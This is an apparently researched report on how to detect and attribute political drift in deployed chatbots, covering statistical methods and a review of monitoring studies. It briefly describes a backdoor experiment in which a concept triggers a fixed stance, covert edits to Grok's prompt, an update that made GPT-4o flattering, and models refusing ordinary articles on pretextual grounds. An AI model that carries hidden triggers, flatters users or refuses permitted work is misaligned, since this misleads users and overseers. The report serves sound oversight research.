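Suppose the embedding test raises an alarm on immigration. The auditor shuffles the topic's 200 answers from the baseline week together with its 200 new ones, and a saved judge scores them all. The average score falls from +0.10 for the baseline answers to −0.15 for the new ones, a shift of 0.25 towards admitting fewer people. This could mean that 25 of the 200 answers went from one extreme to the other, or that 50 went from clear support to neutral.

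To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor finds the change for each of the ten questions separately. These ten changes average −0.25. If their standard deviation is 0.20, the standard error of the average is

0.20/√10 = 0.063.

With only ten questions, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about −0.39 to −0.11. Since the interval excludes zero, the auditor has good evidence of the direction of the change, but its size could be anything from small to large.

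The interval allows for differences between questions, but not for ordinary weekly swings that move all ten together. Scoring the eight baseline rounds shows how large those swings are. If the average usually moves by about 0.07 from one week to the next, a change of 0.25 stands out. The auditor should also score the extra round collected after the alarm, because the round that set off the alarm was singled out for being unusual and its estimate is likely to be somewhat too large.

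### Removing movement caused by the news

Some of the change may be due to events. A chatbot that searches the web could write less favourably about immigration after a week of reports about overcrowded shelters, whichever company runs it. To allow for this, the auditor puts the same questions to other companies' chatbots in the same two weeks and scores their answers with the same judge. If their average change is −0.05, subtracting it leaves

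−0.25 − (−0.05) = −0.20.

The comparison adds uncertainty. The auditor can subtract for each question and calculate a new interval from the ten results. If their standard deviation is still 0.20, the interval is −0.34 to −0.06. If noise in the comparison models raises it to 0.25, the interval is −0.38 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that if nobody had altered the monitored chatbot, its answers would have moved as much as the others' did. This assumption fails if only the monitored chatbot searches the web, because it would then react more to the same news. It also fails if another company updates its model in the same period. This is a realistic risk, since *Changing Tunes*, a 36-week study of models from three companies, found small political shifts that often coincided with new releases.

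Suppose three comparison models changed by −0.01, −0.02 and −0.12. Their average change is −0.05, but most of that comes from one model, which may have had an update. Subtracting the median, −0.02, from the monitored chatbot's change would leave −0.23, whereas subtracting the average would leave −0.20. The auditor should choose the comparison models and the averaging method before any alarm, and check whether those models changed together with the monitored chatbot during the baseline weeks.

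Several companies might also alter their chatbots in the same direction, for example under pressure from the same government. Subtracting the comparison change would then remove part of a real political shift. Publishing both figures makes sense because −0.25 is the change users experienced and −0.20 is how far the chatbot moved relative to its competitors.

### Direction across GPT versions

Researchers have most often measured direction by giving political questionnaires to successive models. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test 100 times to a pinned version of each model. A negative score on the test is left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

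| Model | Economic axis | Standard deviation | Social axis | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −6.59 | 0.78 | −6.07 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | −5.40 | 0.43 | −4.74 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 was closer to the centre than GPT-3.5 on both axes. If we pick one run of each model at random, GPT-3.5 has the more left-wing economic score about 91% of the time. The difference is therefore clear, although Weber and colleagues call it negligible in practice.

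Part of the difference may come from milder replies rather than different positions. Across all runs, including some in which the model played an assigned political role, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%. Strong replies presumably push a score further from the centre, so a model that avoids them looks more moderate even if it takes the same side on every statement. An auditor can check for this by rescoring the replies with only two options, agree and disagree.

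Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) extended this work to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*. They used dated model identifiers, asked questions in several wordings and tested whether the differences between versions were larger than chance would explain. Across 4,000 answers, newer models appeared less left-leaning, though their replies to personality questionnaires still resembled those of progressive people.

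That trend may not have continued. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a public tracker on which GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all models on both axes and GPT-4o was among the most moderate. The tracker uses its own procedure, so its results may not be comparable with those of Aksoy and colleagues. Their study compares fixed versions, so it can show how one release differs from the next, but not whether a chatbot was changed between releases.

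### Direction across Grok's prompts

The *New York Times* analysis of Grok in 2025 examined changes between releases. The reporters changed only the system prompt, so differences between the answers should be due to the prompt or to chance. This makes the analysis better evidence about the prompt's effect than a comparison of old and new answers from X, where several things could have changed at once.

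The published summaries of the result differ. The Decoder reports that on social topics such as abortion, Grok "still leaned left" by 11 July, while the *Times* passage that FlowingData quotes says those answers had moved to the left. Only the second describes a change, since a model can lean left while moving right.

The number of answers that moved each way is weak evidence of an overall shift. In the earlier example, 22 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The split between economic and social questions is more informative, but it had exceptions. For example, on 8 July Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and with the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff".

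### Direction during training

Developers can see more than outsiders, because they can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. *Value Drifts* put 550 questions on 11 topics to each checkpoint of small Llama and Qwen models to measure how far and how quickly their stances moved. It defines drift magnitude as the change in the probability of a stance between two checkpoints, and drift time as the fraction of training that passes before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest value.

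Training on example answers had large and rapid effects. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. With Alpaca, a set of computer-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only one point, while support for immigration rose by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a clear political shift can be a side effect.

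The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which understates some of their own results. On climate change, one training method raised the probability of support by 27 points and lowered opposition by 3, which would move a stance score by 0.30, more than the change in the running example. When the researchers paired answers that took opposite sides, another method raised support for immigration by 53 points, while a third left it unchanged.

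An outside auditor cannot repeat this work on a commercial model without the developer's checkpoints. Outsiders see only the finished release, so a gradual change over weeks of training looks sudden to them.

### When there are no earlier answers

An auditor who starts after a suspected change has no baseline. If the provider still offers an older pinned version, the auditor can question it now, as Weber and colleagues did, though this will not recover an old system prompt. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the model with its competitors. *Propaganda AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method for this called RAVEN, which looks for answers that are both unusually uniform and unlike those of other models.

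RAVEN prompts a model about a topic in several wordings and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. RAVEN then calculates semantic entropy, which is low when most answers fall into one group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. RAVEN flags a topic when the model's entropy is low and its answers differ from those of its peers.

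The researchers first showed that the problem is possible by training a model on a small biased collection of texts until an ordinary concept, such as an ideology or a public figure, triggered a fixed stance. Audits that search for rare trigger words would miss this. They then tested five model families with 360 prompts per model on 12 sensitive topics, and found recurring differences specific to one model on nine of the topics.

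Differences appeared on nine of 12 topics, so a flag is too common to be evidence of tampering by itself. A model may have given the same unusual answers since its release because of its training data, its developer's policy or the laws of its home country. It may also have become unusual by staying the same while its competitors changed. RAVEN can also miss real changes. If a provider moves an unusual model towards the majority view, the flag disappears, and if all the providers' models shift together, none stands out.

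A flag still helps the auditor decide what to investigate. The auditor can start a baseline on that topic immediately and look for saved answers from before the suspected date.

### When a move makes the model more accurate

Suppose an update corrects a chatbot's false claim that immigrants commit most of a country's crimes. The chatbot's stance score will probably rise, because the false claim was an argument for admitting fewer people. People disagree about whether the auditor should report this as a political move.

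One view is that a provider should not be penalised for a shift that makes its model more accurate. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that political neutrality may not serve the public, because misinformation is more common in right-leaning political discussion. They also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If auditors treated every such shift as bias, companies could improve their scores by making their models less accurate.

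The opposing argument is that a shift in the model influences readers in the same direction whatever the reason for it. If a provider corrected only the errors that favour one side, the model would move politically even though every correction was true. People also disagree about which claims are settled. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants AI systems to be accurate on facts but neutral between lawful views about values. This standard allows factual corrections but leaves open how to tell facts from values.

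Grok's answers about political violence show that this boundary can be hard to apply. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that The Decoder says several studies support. Musk objected, and under the 6 July prompt Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. The second answer moved to the right, but it doesn't strictly contradict the first, since one side could commit more attacks while the other kills more people. A fact-checker would have to judge each claim separately and consider what each answer left out.

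Companies differ on the goal too. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", while OpenAI emphasises objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics to detect problems such as personal opinions and one-sided coverage. A provider could meet one company's standard and fail another's. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily what most people would agree on, so moving to the centre does not resolve this disagreement either.

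The most defensible approach is to report every movement, measure accuracy separately, and divide the questions into those about facts and those about values. Suppose four of the ten immigration questions are factual and moved by an average of −0.40, while the six about values moved by an average of −0.15, giving the overall change of −0.25. If the changes on the six value questions have a standard deviation of 0.16, the 95% interval for their average change runs from −0.32 to +0.02, which includes zero. The auditor could then say that the chatbot's factual claims had moved towards the case for admitting fewer people, and whether they had become more or less accurate. But the evidence that its treatment of values had moved would be too weak for a public claim.

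## What repeated monitoring of deployed models has found

Several researchers have repeatedly asked commercial models the same questions over periods from a month to more than a year. Most stored the answers, plotted them and looked for changes afterwards, which is a simpler approach than the tests described so far.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and influential study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions from opinion surveys, GPT-4 gave an answer 97.6% of the time in March but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Between two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was not due to chance.

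### Almost daily questions before the 2024 election

Cen and colleagues questioned 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could reach them only if the provider changed something. The researchers set the temperature of these eight models to 0.

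One study looked for changes by turning each answer into an embedding and measuring its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the average embedding of all the model's answers to that question over the whole study period. Averaging these distances over many questions gives one number per model per day. When these numbers are plotted over time, a step change appears as a jump to a new level.

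The graphs show steps on three dates. The step on 2 October appears only for GPT-4o and has a clear explanation, since the general name "GPT-4o" switched from the May version of the model to the August version. The step on 24 September has no known cause. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appears in questions that events might affect but not in those whose answers should stay stable, although the model had no access to the news. The step on 3 September also has no known cause. It appears for several Claude and GPT models but not for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it is prominent in predictions of the election result and of exit polls but absent from questions about how the election works.

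These changes were small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the popular vote both before and after 3 September. Before that date, it typically answered a question about the vote by explaining that nobody could accurately predict it. Afterwards, it typically apologised first and then gave much the same explanation. The step is statistically clear because the new wording persisted across many questions.

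The step on 3 September is also odd because rival companies seldom change their models on the same day. The researchers had requested a pinned identifier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that model should not have changed at all. They also switched to a different Perplexity model that day. The coincidence does not prove anything, but a change in the researchers' own software is worth ruling out before attributing the step to the two companies.

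To save money, Cen and colleagues also cut every answer off after 128 tokens, which hid changes. The models with web search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, so their answers looked artificially alike. The researchers think this is why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search seemed to have none of the steps that the ordinary version had.

The daily averages fluctuated even without web search and at temperature 0, most of all for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the researchers could not find the cause. The method would also need adapting for live use, because it compares each answer with an average over the whole study, which an auditor working on 3 September would not yet have had.

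### Refusals on Israel and abortion

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks which subjects models refuse to discuss. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, which come mostly from the research of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The system sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by an article, then searches the reply for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Wikipedia articles are mostly neutral in tone, so a refusal is probably due to the subject rather than the tone.

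AI Watchman tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks, because one round took about ten days. It tested OpenAI's separate moderation filter weekly. In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on subjects sensitive in China.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such increase. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been reacting to pressure over the war in Gaza, but the percentages are based on few articles. If this topic had the usual ten, refusals rose from two to six. That could mean four articles switched from accepted to refused and none switched the other way. If each switch were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in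 eight. Because the study tracked 421 topics, a jump of this size in one of them is weak evidence of a new policy.

The evidence on abortion is better. In the round dated 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, because it refused two articles it had previously repeated. Its replies mentioned "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate for the same category reached 30%. The researchers then sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

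| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts | Result in the regular rounds |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 | Refused |
| Abortion | 88 | Refused |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 | Not refused |
| Skilled worker (control) | 0 | Not refused |

The third article shows why one answer per round is too few. The regular rounds had recorded it as accepted, but GPT-4.1 now refused it three times in four. This refusal rate also suggests that the model's behaviour changed. If the model had always refused this article 75% of the time, the chance of it accepting the article in, say, four earlier rounds would have been 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they can't tell by how much because they had no repeated answers from before the rise.

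Metaxa and Engler also note that the Texas legislature was debating a bill against abortion medication, which passed on 3 September. AI Watchman dates each round by the day it finished, so some answers dated 2 September may have been up to ten days older. The timing is therefore less exact than it appears, though a connection is still possible because the bill was already in the news. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate was back to its earlier level a week later. OpenAI announced no change of policy in either case.

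Refusals can be hard to interpret and to count. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in about 70% of its refusals, but it refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long after repeating more than 380 longer articles. The researchers also had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect refusals by GPT-5, because it words them differently. Some replies neither refuse nor do what the user asked. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek wrote a different one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman does not count such replies as refusals, so if a provider trained a model to rewrite texts instead of refusing to repeat them, the graph would show an improvement.

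### A slow movement to the right

*Changing Tunes* reports how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered weekly questions over 36 weeks. The 200 questions covered 12 political topics and were based on real changes in regulation, for example on tariffs. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers shifted slightly to the right, and the shift grew as the study went on. It was larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with a new release. Aksoy and colleagues similarly found that newer GPT versions appear less left-leaning than older ones.

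A trend of this kind could consist of many small steps. If each new release is slightly further to the right than the last and stays there, the average over several models and topics will look like gradual drift. To tell steps from gradual drift, an auditor would have to plot each model separately and mark the release dates.

The study also found that the models hedged more over time. Hedging moves a slightly left-leaning average towards zero, so it could account for part of the trend. GPT-4's milder replies may have had a similar effect in the comparison with GPT-3.5.

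### A month of daily judgments

Vasilyev monitored the five chatbot configurations from 13 September to 12 October 2026, in the weeks before the American midterm elections. Twice a day, each configuration rated the 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, giving a confidence level and a short comment with each rating. This produced 16,500 judgments.

The chatbots mostly agreed with each other. All of them rated the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and those of both Trump administrations negatively. When two configurations rated the same action on the same day, they disagreed about whether its effect was good or bad only 4.3% of the time. Three changes stood out from this general pattern.

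The clearest change was in Mistral's chatbot. On 27 September its incognito mode acquired a new name, and the next day the separate "Think" option disappeared. Mistral's release notes confirm that it was moving users to a new product in phases. From 27 September the chatbot's comments on presidential actions were about three times as long, at 90 characters instead of 31. Its average confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, and the average size of its ratings fell from 3.2 to 2.5. On five of the eight measures that Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the move did not overlap with the range before it. The ratings also came closer to those of the other chatbots. Mistral does not state which model the new product uses, so the technical cause is only partly known even in this case.

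The second change affected Claude Sonnet 5 on the six days when it gave a different knowledge cutoff date. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days, and it rated the reforms as less controversial and their effects as smaller. On one day in the middle of the episode, both the cutoff date and its other answers returned to normal. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

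The third change was visible only in the judgments. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral at both effort settings Vasilyev used. At the higher setting, the share of actions it rated zero rose from 2.5% to 14%. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, and the cause is unknown.

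Because Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data, a test comparing them with the other days would exaggerate the evidence. The paper instead compares all the days before the release with all the days after it. This groups four ordinary days with the five unusual ones, but the difference is still significant on 11 of 12 measures.

None of the three changes clearly favoured a party. On the unusual days, Opus's ratings moved towards zero for all four administrations. A monitor with a single left–right score could still easily have reported a political shift. Averaged over all the chatbots, Democratic administrations scored about 4.2 points higher than Republican ones. If every rating shrank in the same proportion as Opus's did at the lower setting, that gap would fall to about 3.0, which would look like a move to the right.

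The study lasted only a month and used a single English prompt for each set of items. Vasilyev found the changes by examining the data afterwards and warns that smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

### The same endpoint two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change in ChatGPT-5's endpoint, whose behaviour reversed from mostly harmful in mid-August 2025 to mostly helpful in early October. Their August figures come from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark with the same kind of simulated user. To compare the two months, they kept only the 14 opening prompts that both tests had used, and they used grades from the same dated version of GPT-5 for both.

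The result could still be an artefact if the simulated user or the grader had started to behave differently. The best evidence against this is that GPT-4o's endpoint, tested in the same way, scored about the same on both occasions. Auditors can use the same safeguard if every round includes a model that is unlikely to change.

Kirgis and colleagues requested "gpt-5-chat-latest", a general name that OpenAI offers for following the model in ChatGPT, so updates behind that name are to be expected. Their claim that behaviour changed even though the version remained the same therefore goes too far. The comparison does show that a published result about this endpoint could be wrong within two months, without any change in the name.

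### A pinned model after one year

Since July 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, and one audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit result holds for that long. The experiment concerned investment rather than politics, but it is unusually informative for auditors because it used a pinned model identifier and included a second comparison over a shorter period.

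In the experiment, a model plays an investor. It reads a short pitch for a start-up and decides whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. There are 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins. There are six universities, one elite and one less prestigious in each of the United States, Britain and China. Facchini presented each of the 216 resulting founders to each model 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

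The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. A year later, only one of them, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier and by the same route. Facchini tested it again on 14 September 2026, together with five newer models, and ran a third wave on 18 and 19 October with six different pitches. The three waves comprised 248,400 calls over 13 months. The first two used character-for-character identical prompt text.

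The table shows nine effects for GPT-4.1, each given as a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In the first wave, for example, founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others, a d of 0.47. The comparison groups are white American names for the origins and American universities for the last two rows.

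| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p-value by calls | p-value by names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
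| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

Both p-values are for the change from September 2025 to September 2026, and both are corrected for testing nine effects. The first treats each call as independent evidence. By that test, four effects changed significantly, and the advantage of French names disappeared entirely. But the 900 calls with French founders in each run used only six names, with 150 calls each. If the model's response to just one or two of those names had changed, the result would still look like a change for French founders in general. The second p-value therefore treats each name, rather than each call, as independent evidence. By this stricter test, no single effect changed significantly.

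Facchini also tested whether the nine effects changed as a group, since several moderate changes can together be strong evidence even if none is convincing alone. With the data grouped by name, this joint test gave a p-value of 0.005. Facchini therefore concludes that the pattern of bias changed, but does not claim that any particular effect did. This conclusion deserves some caution. Facchini tested the single effects with a resampling method suited to small numbers of names, but the joint p-value comes from a standard formula. Such formulas tend to produce p-values that are too small when a test combines many effects and has few groups, here nine effects and 36 names.

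The October wave shows how far GPT-4.1 moved in five weeks, which gives a baseline for judging the change over the year. The elite advantage changed about ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks, and the effect of a French name about four times as much. The results for women and Latinx founders changed about equally over both periods, so their change over the year could easily be ordinary variation.

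These ratios are consistent with either sudden or gradual change. A year is about ten times as long as five weeks, so steady drift would also produce about ten times as much change. The ratios are also unstable when the five-week change is tiny. For the elite advantage, the five-week change was only about 0.01, and if it had been 0.03, the ratio would have been about three.

The yardstick does not apply to other models either. Over the same five weeks, the elite advantage of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged identifier. This exceeded GPT-4.1's change in a year, and it remained significant when Facchini counted names. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run in September, so even a large change in that model may be ordinary variation. Facchini repeated the measurement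 only once for each model, which is not enough to establish how much any of them usually varies.

An average could again obscure where the change occurred. The fall in GPT-4.1's elite advantage came almost entirely from American universities, where it dropped from about €29,000 to €18,000, while in Britain and China it barely moved. Between DeepSeek's older and newer models, the elite advantage among founders who received money shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in who received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who recorded only the amounts would have reported that the newer model was fairer.

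The direction of the main bias did not change. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across models from five companies. Facchini argues from this that a whole class of models can share a lasting bias, while the evidence about any one model goes out of date.

The study does not establish why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI may have replaced the model or altered the servers, filters or settings around it. The claim that the first answers came from GPT-4.1 depends on the program that collected them, because Facchini did not save the model name that the endpoint returned in 2025 and OpenAI's billing records no longer go back that far.

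### Steps, drift and a two-day change

The studies differ most in how frequent their rounds of questions were. The fourth column of the table gives the chance that a two-day change would overlap with a round of questions, assuming the change could begin at any time during the study.

| Study | Rounds | What changed | Overlap with a two-day change | Was a cause confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Almost daily for 16 weeks | Steps on three dates, some gradual drift and unexplained noise | Almost certain | For one date |
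| Dai and colleagues | Every two weeks | Two jumps in refusals | 86%, but for only part of the round | No |
| *Changing Tunes* | Weekly for 36 weeks | Slow drift to the right | 29% | No, but it often coincided with releases |
| Vasilyev | Daily for 30 days | One lasting step, two temporary ones and slight gradual drift | Certain | For one change |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two dates about seven weeks apart | One reversal, at an unknown pace | About 4% | No |
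| Facchini | Three dates in 13 months | Changes in GPT-4.1 and Claude, at an unknown pace | About 1% | No |

Only the two daily studies could show that a change was abrupt, and both also found gradual drift. Cen and colleagues report drift alongside the steps, and Vasilyev found that a chatbot's ratings of the presidential actions differed slightly more when they were collected more days apart. Only *Changing Tunes* describes a gradual trend in one political direction. The last two studies left such wide gaps between rounds that a step and a slow drift would look identical in their results.

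Even a study that was running during a brief change might have missed it. A round of AI Watchman takes about ten days, so a two-day change would affect at most about a fifth of the answers, or roughly two articles per topic. Cen and colleagues looked for lasting step changes, and a two-day change might have looked like another unexplained fluctuation on their graphs. Vasilyev's daily runs would have had the best chance of detecting a brief change, but each day's two runs were back to back, so a 16-hour change, like Grok's in July 2025, could have fallen between one day's session and the next.

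Weekly checks would have had a fair chance of coinciding with the longer episodes. Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five days of one week, so a weekly check would have had a five-in-seven chance of falling on one of them. But it would have produced only one odd result, which an auditor might well have dismissed.

Excluding gradual drift, the table lists 11 changes. Outside evidence points to a cause for only two, the October 2024 update to GPT-4o and Mistral's new product. Neither was a case of political steering. The changes on Israel and abortion most strongly suggest a political motive, but only their timing supports that explanation. Hourly checks of endpoints have found many more changes, but they do not show how those changes affected the answers.

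No rule fixed in advance raised an alarm in any of these studies. The researchers noticed the changes in graphs or searched for them at the end, so the studies do not show how many false alarms a live monitor would have produced. None of the six studies monitored a model from xAI, although Grok's behaviour in 2025 provides the best-known examples of sudden directional change.

### The case for permanent monitoring

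Each of these projects except AI Watchman was designed to end. In August 2026 Metaxa and Engler argued that researchers need permanent systems that question many models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics. Metaxa is also an AI Watchman researcher.

Their argument starts from the number of people affected. In a March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. In a February poll, 39% of voters said they were somewhat or very likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. Experiments have found that political messages written by language models can be about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people.

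Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits are not enough because models are dynamic, their answers are ephemeral, the models are embedded in larger products, and the answers are increasingly personalised. They abbreviate these reasons as DEEP.

The strongest argument for keeping a permanent record of chatbots' answers is that it would be useful even to people who aren't investigating providers. A political scientist who wants to know in 2028 whether chatbots affected turnout in the 2026 midterms would need answers stored in 2026. Metaxa and Engler compare the record to the long-running surveys that economists and sociologists use to follow families and workers over decades.

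The fourth reason partly counts against the proposal. Most monitors use clean accounts, and as personalisation grows, fewer people will see the answers those accounts receive. To cover different kinds of users, a monitor would need many more accounts and questions, which would cost more.

Cost is already the main obstacle. Dai and colleagues paid about $10 for one round with DeepSeek in two languages, $55 with GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 with GPT-5. Weekly rounds with all three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year with one answer per question. Metaxa and Engler say that a reliable result takes 15 to 25 repetitions of each question (the running example uses 20). At the same prices, that would cost about $168,000 to $358,000 a year, not counting staff or any additional companies or languages.

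Much of this spending would add little. AI Watchman sends entire Wikipedia articles and asks the model to return them, which uses about 19 million input tokens per round and a similar number of output tokens. Short questions on a dozen topics would cost far less. A monitor could also ask each question once in an ordinary week and repeat it only when the answer changes, as Dai and colleagues did for abortion. It would then have only one answer per question from each week before the change, so it could confirm the new behaviour but not measure the difference precisely.

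Facchini proposes a less demanding approach, in which organisations repeat an audit when something signals a change, such as a retirement notice or a new version label in the model's responses. This works for announced changes, but it would not have worked for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, when there was no notice and the published system prompt stayed the same. Nothing would have triggered Facchini's own comparison of GPT-4.1 either, so the paper recommends that organisations keep checking the models they use.

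To pay for permanent monitoring, Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to give researchers cheaper access, and they want foundations and universities to share one system instead of each building their own. They also hope a future American administration will fund the work through the National Science Foundation. They warn against depending on the companies' goodwill, because social media companies gave researchers access to their data and later restricted it. Cheaper access could create the same dependence, since a company could withdraw the discount from researchers whose findings it disliked.

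The last obstacle is legal. Some social media companies have sued researchers, and Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies may do the same. They want legislators to protect people who audit and monitor models in the public interest, and universities to be ready to defend them. A permanent monitor needs this protection more than a single audit does, because if a company blocks the monitor's accounts or wins an injunction, it leaves a gap in the record that nobody can fill later.

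## Finding out what was changed and whether it was deliberate

The monitoring studies found 11 changes other than gradual drift, and outside evidence suggested a cause for only two of them. Answers alone rarely reveal the cause, because different events can shift them in the same way. In the running example, the chatbot's average score on immigration fell by 0.25. The same 200 answers could result if the provider had added a sentence to the system prompt, retrained the model, or given some news sites more weight in its search index, or if a fault had stopped the search tool from finding documents on one side of the debate.

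Intent is even harder to establish, because "deliberate" can mean that someone meant to make the edit, that they meant it to have this effect, or that the company approved it. OpenAI meant to update GPT-4o in April 2025 but did not mean to make it flattering. According to xAI, whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 wanted a particular political response, but the company had not approved the edit. An auditor who writes that a provider "deliberately shifted" its chatbot is making all three claims and needs evidence for each.

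### Narrowing down the cause

The auditor can rule out some explanations by comparing the model's answers with those of other companies' models, which the auditor may already be monitoring to account for the effects of news. The auditor can then compare the answers with those from the provider's own endpoint and from the chatbot with search turned off, and finally check the model name that the endpoint returns with each answer.

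| Comparison | Result | What it largely rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' models | They moved by a similar amount | A change at this provider alone | News, or a fault in the auditor's software or judge |
| Other companies' models | Only this chatbot moved | Most faults in the auditor's software | Any change at this provider, or news that only this chatbot retrieves |
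| Endpoint | It moved too | An edit to the chatbot's prompt alone | New weights, or a filter or fault that affects both products |
| Endpoint | Only the chatbot moved | New weights in both products | The chatbot's prompt, search, routing, or a different model version |
| Search turned off | The shift is still there | A change in search alone | New weights, prompt or filters |
| Search turned off | The shift disappears | Most kinds of retraining | The search index, the news, or instructions used only with search |
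| Model name returned | It changed | An edit to the prompt alone | A new model, perhaps with a new prompt |
| Model name returned | It stayed the same | Very little | Everything above, including a new model |

The search comparison, like the endpoint one, needs its own baseline. Suppose the average score fell from +0.10 to −0.15 with search on, but only from +0.08 to +0.06 with search off. The shifts are −0.25 and −0.02, a difference of −0.23. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the ten questions, its 95% interval runs from −0.41 to −0.05, which is good evidence that the shift depends on search. With only the new averages, −0.15 and +0.06, the auditor could not tell whether the gap was new. Collecting five answers per question with search off would add 600 answers to each weekly round, or 12 hours at the rate assumed earlier.

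Turning search off may also change the system prompt. Anthropic explains that Claude chats with search on use different versions of the system prompt from the published one. A shift that disappears without search could therefore come from the system prompt instead of the search index. To tell which, the auditor can save the pages that the chatbot cites each week, then turn search off and paste the old pages into some chats and the new pages into others. If the answers differ by about as much as the original shift, the change in retrieved pages is enough to explain it. If they hardly differ, the system prompt is the more likely cause.

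Sometimes several components produce a behaviour together. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, looked up what Elon Musk had said. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, then searched for the views of Musk or the company to match them. The behaviour depended on the model's reasoning and on search, but xAI tried to correct it by adding a line to the prompt that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". An auditor who learned only that a new prompt had fixed a problem might wrongly conclude that an earlier prompt had caused it.

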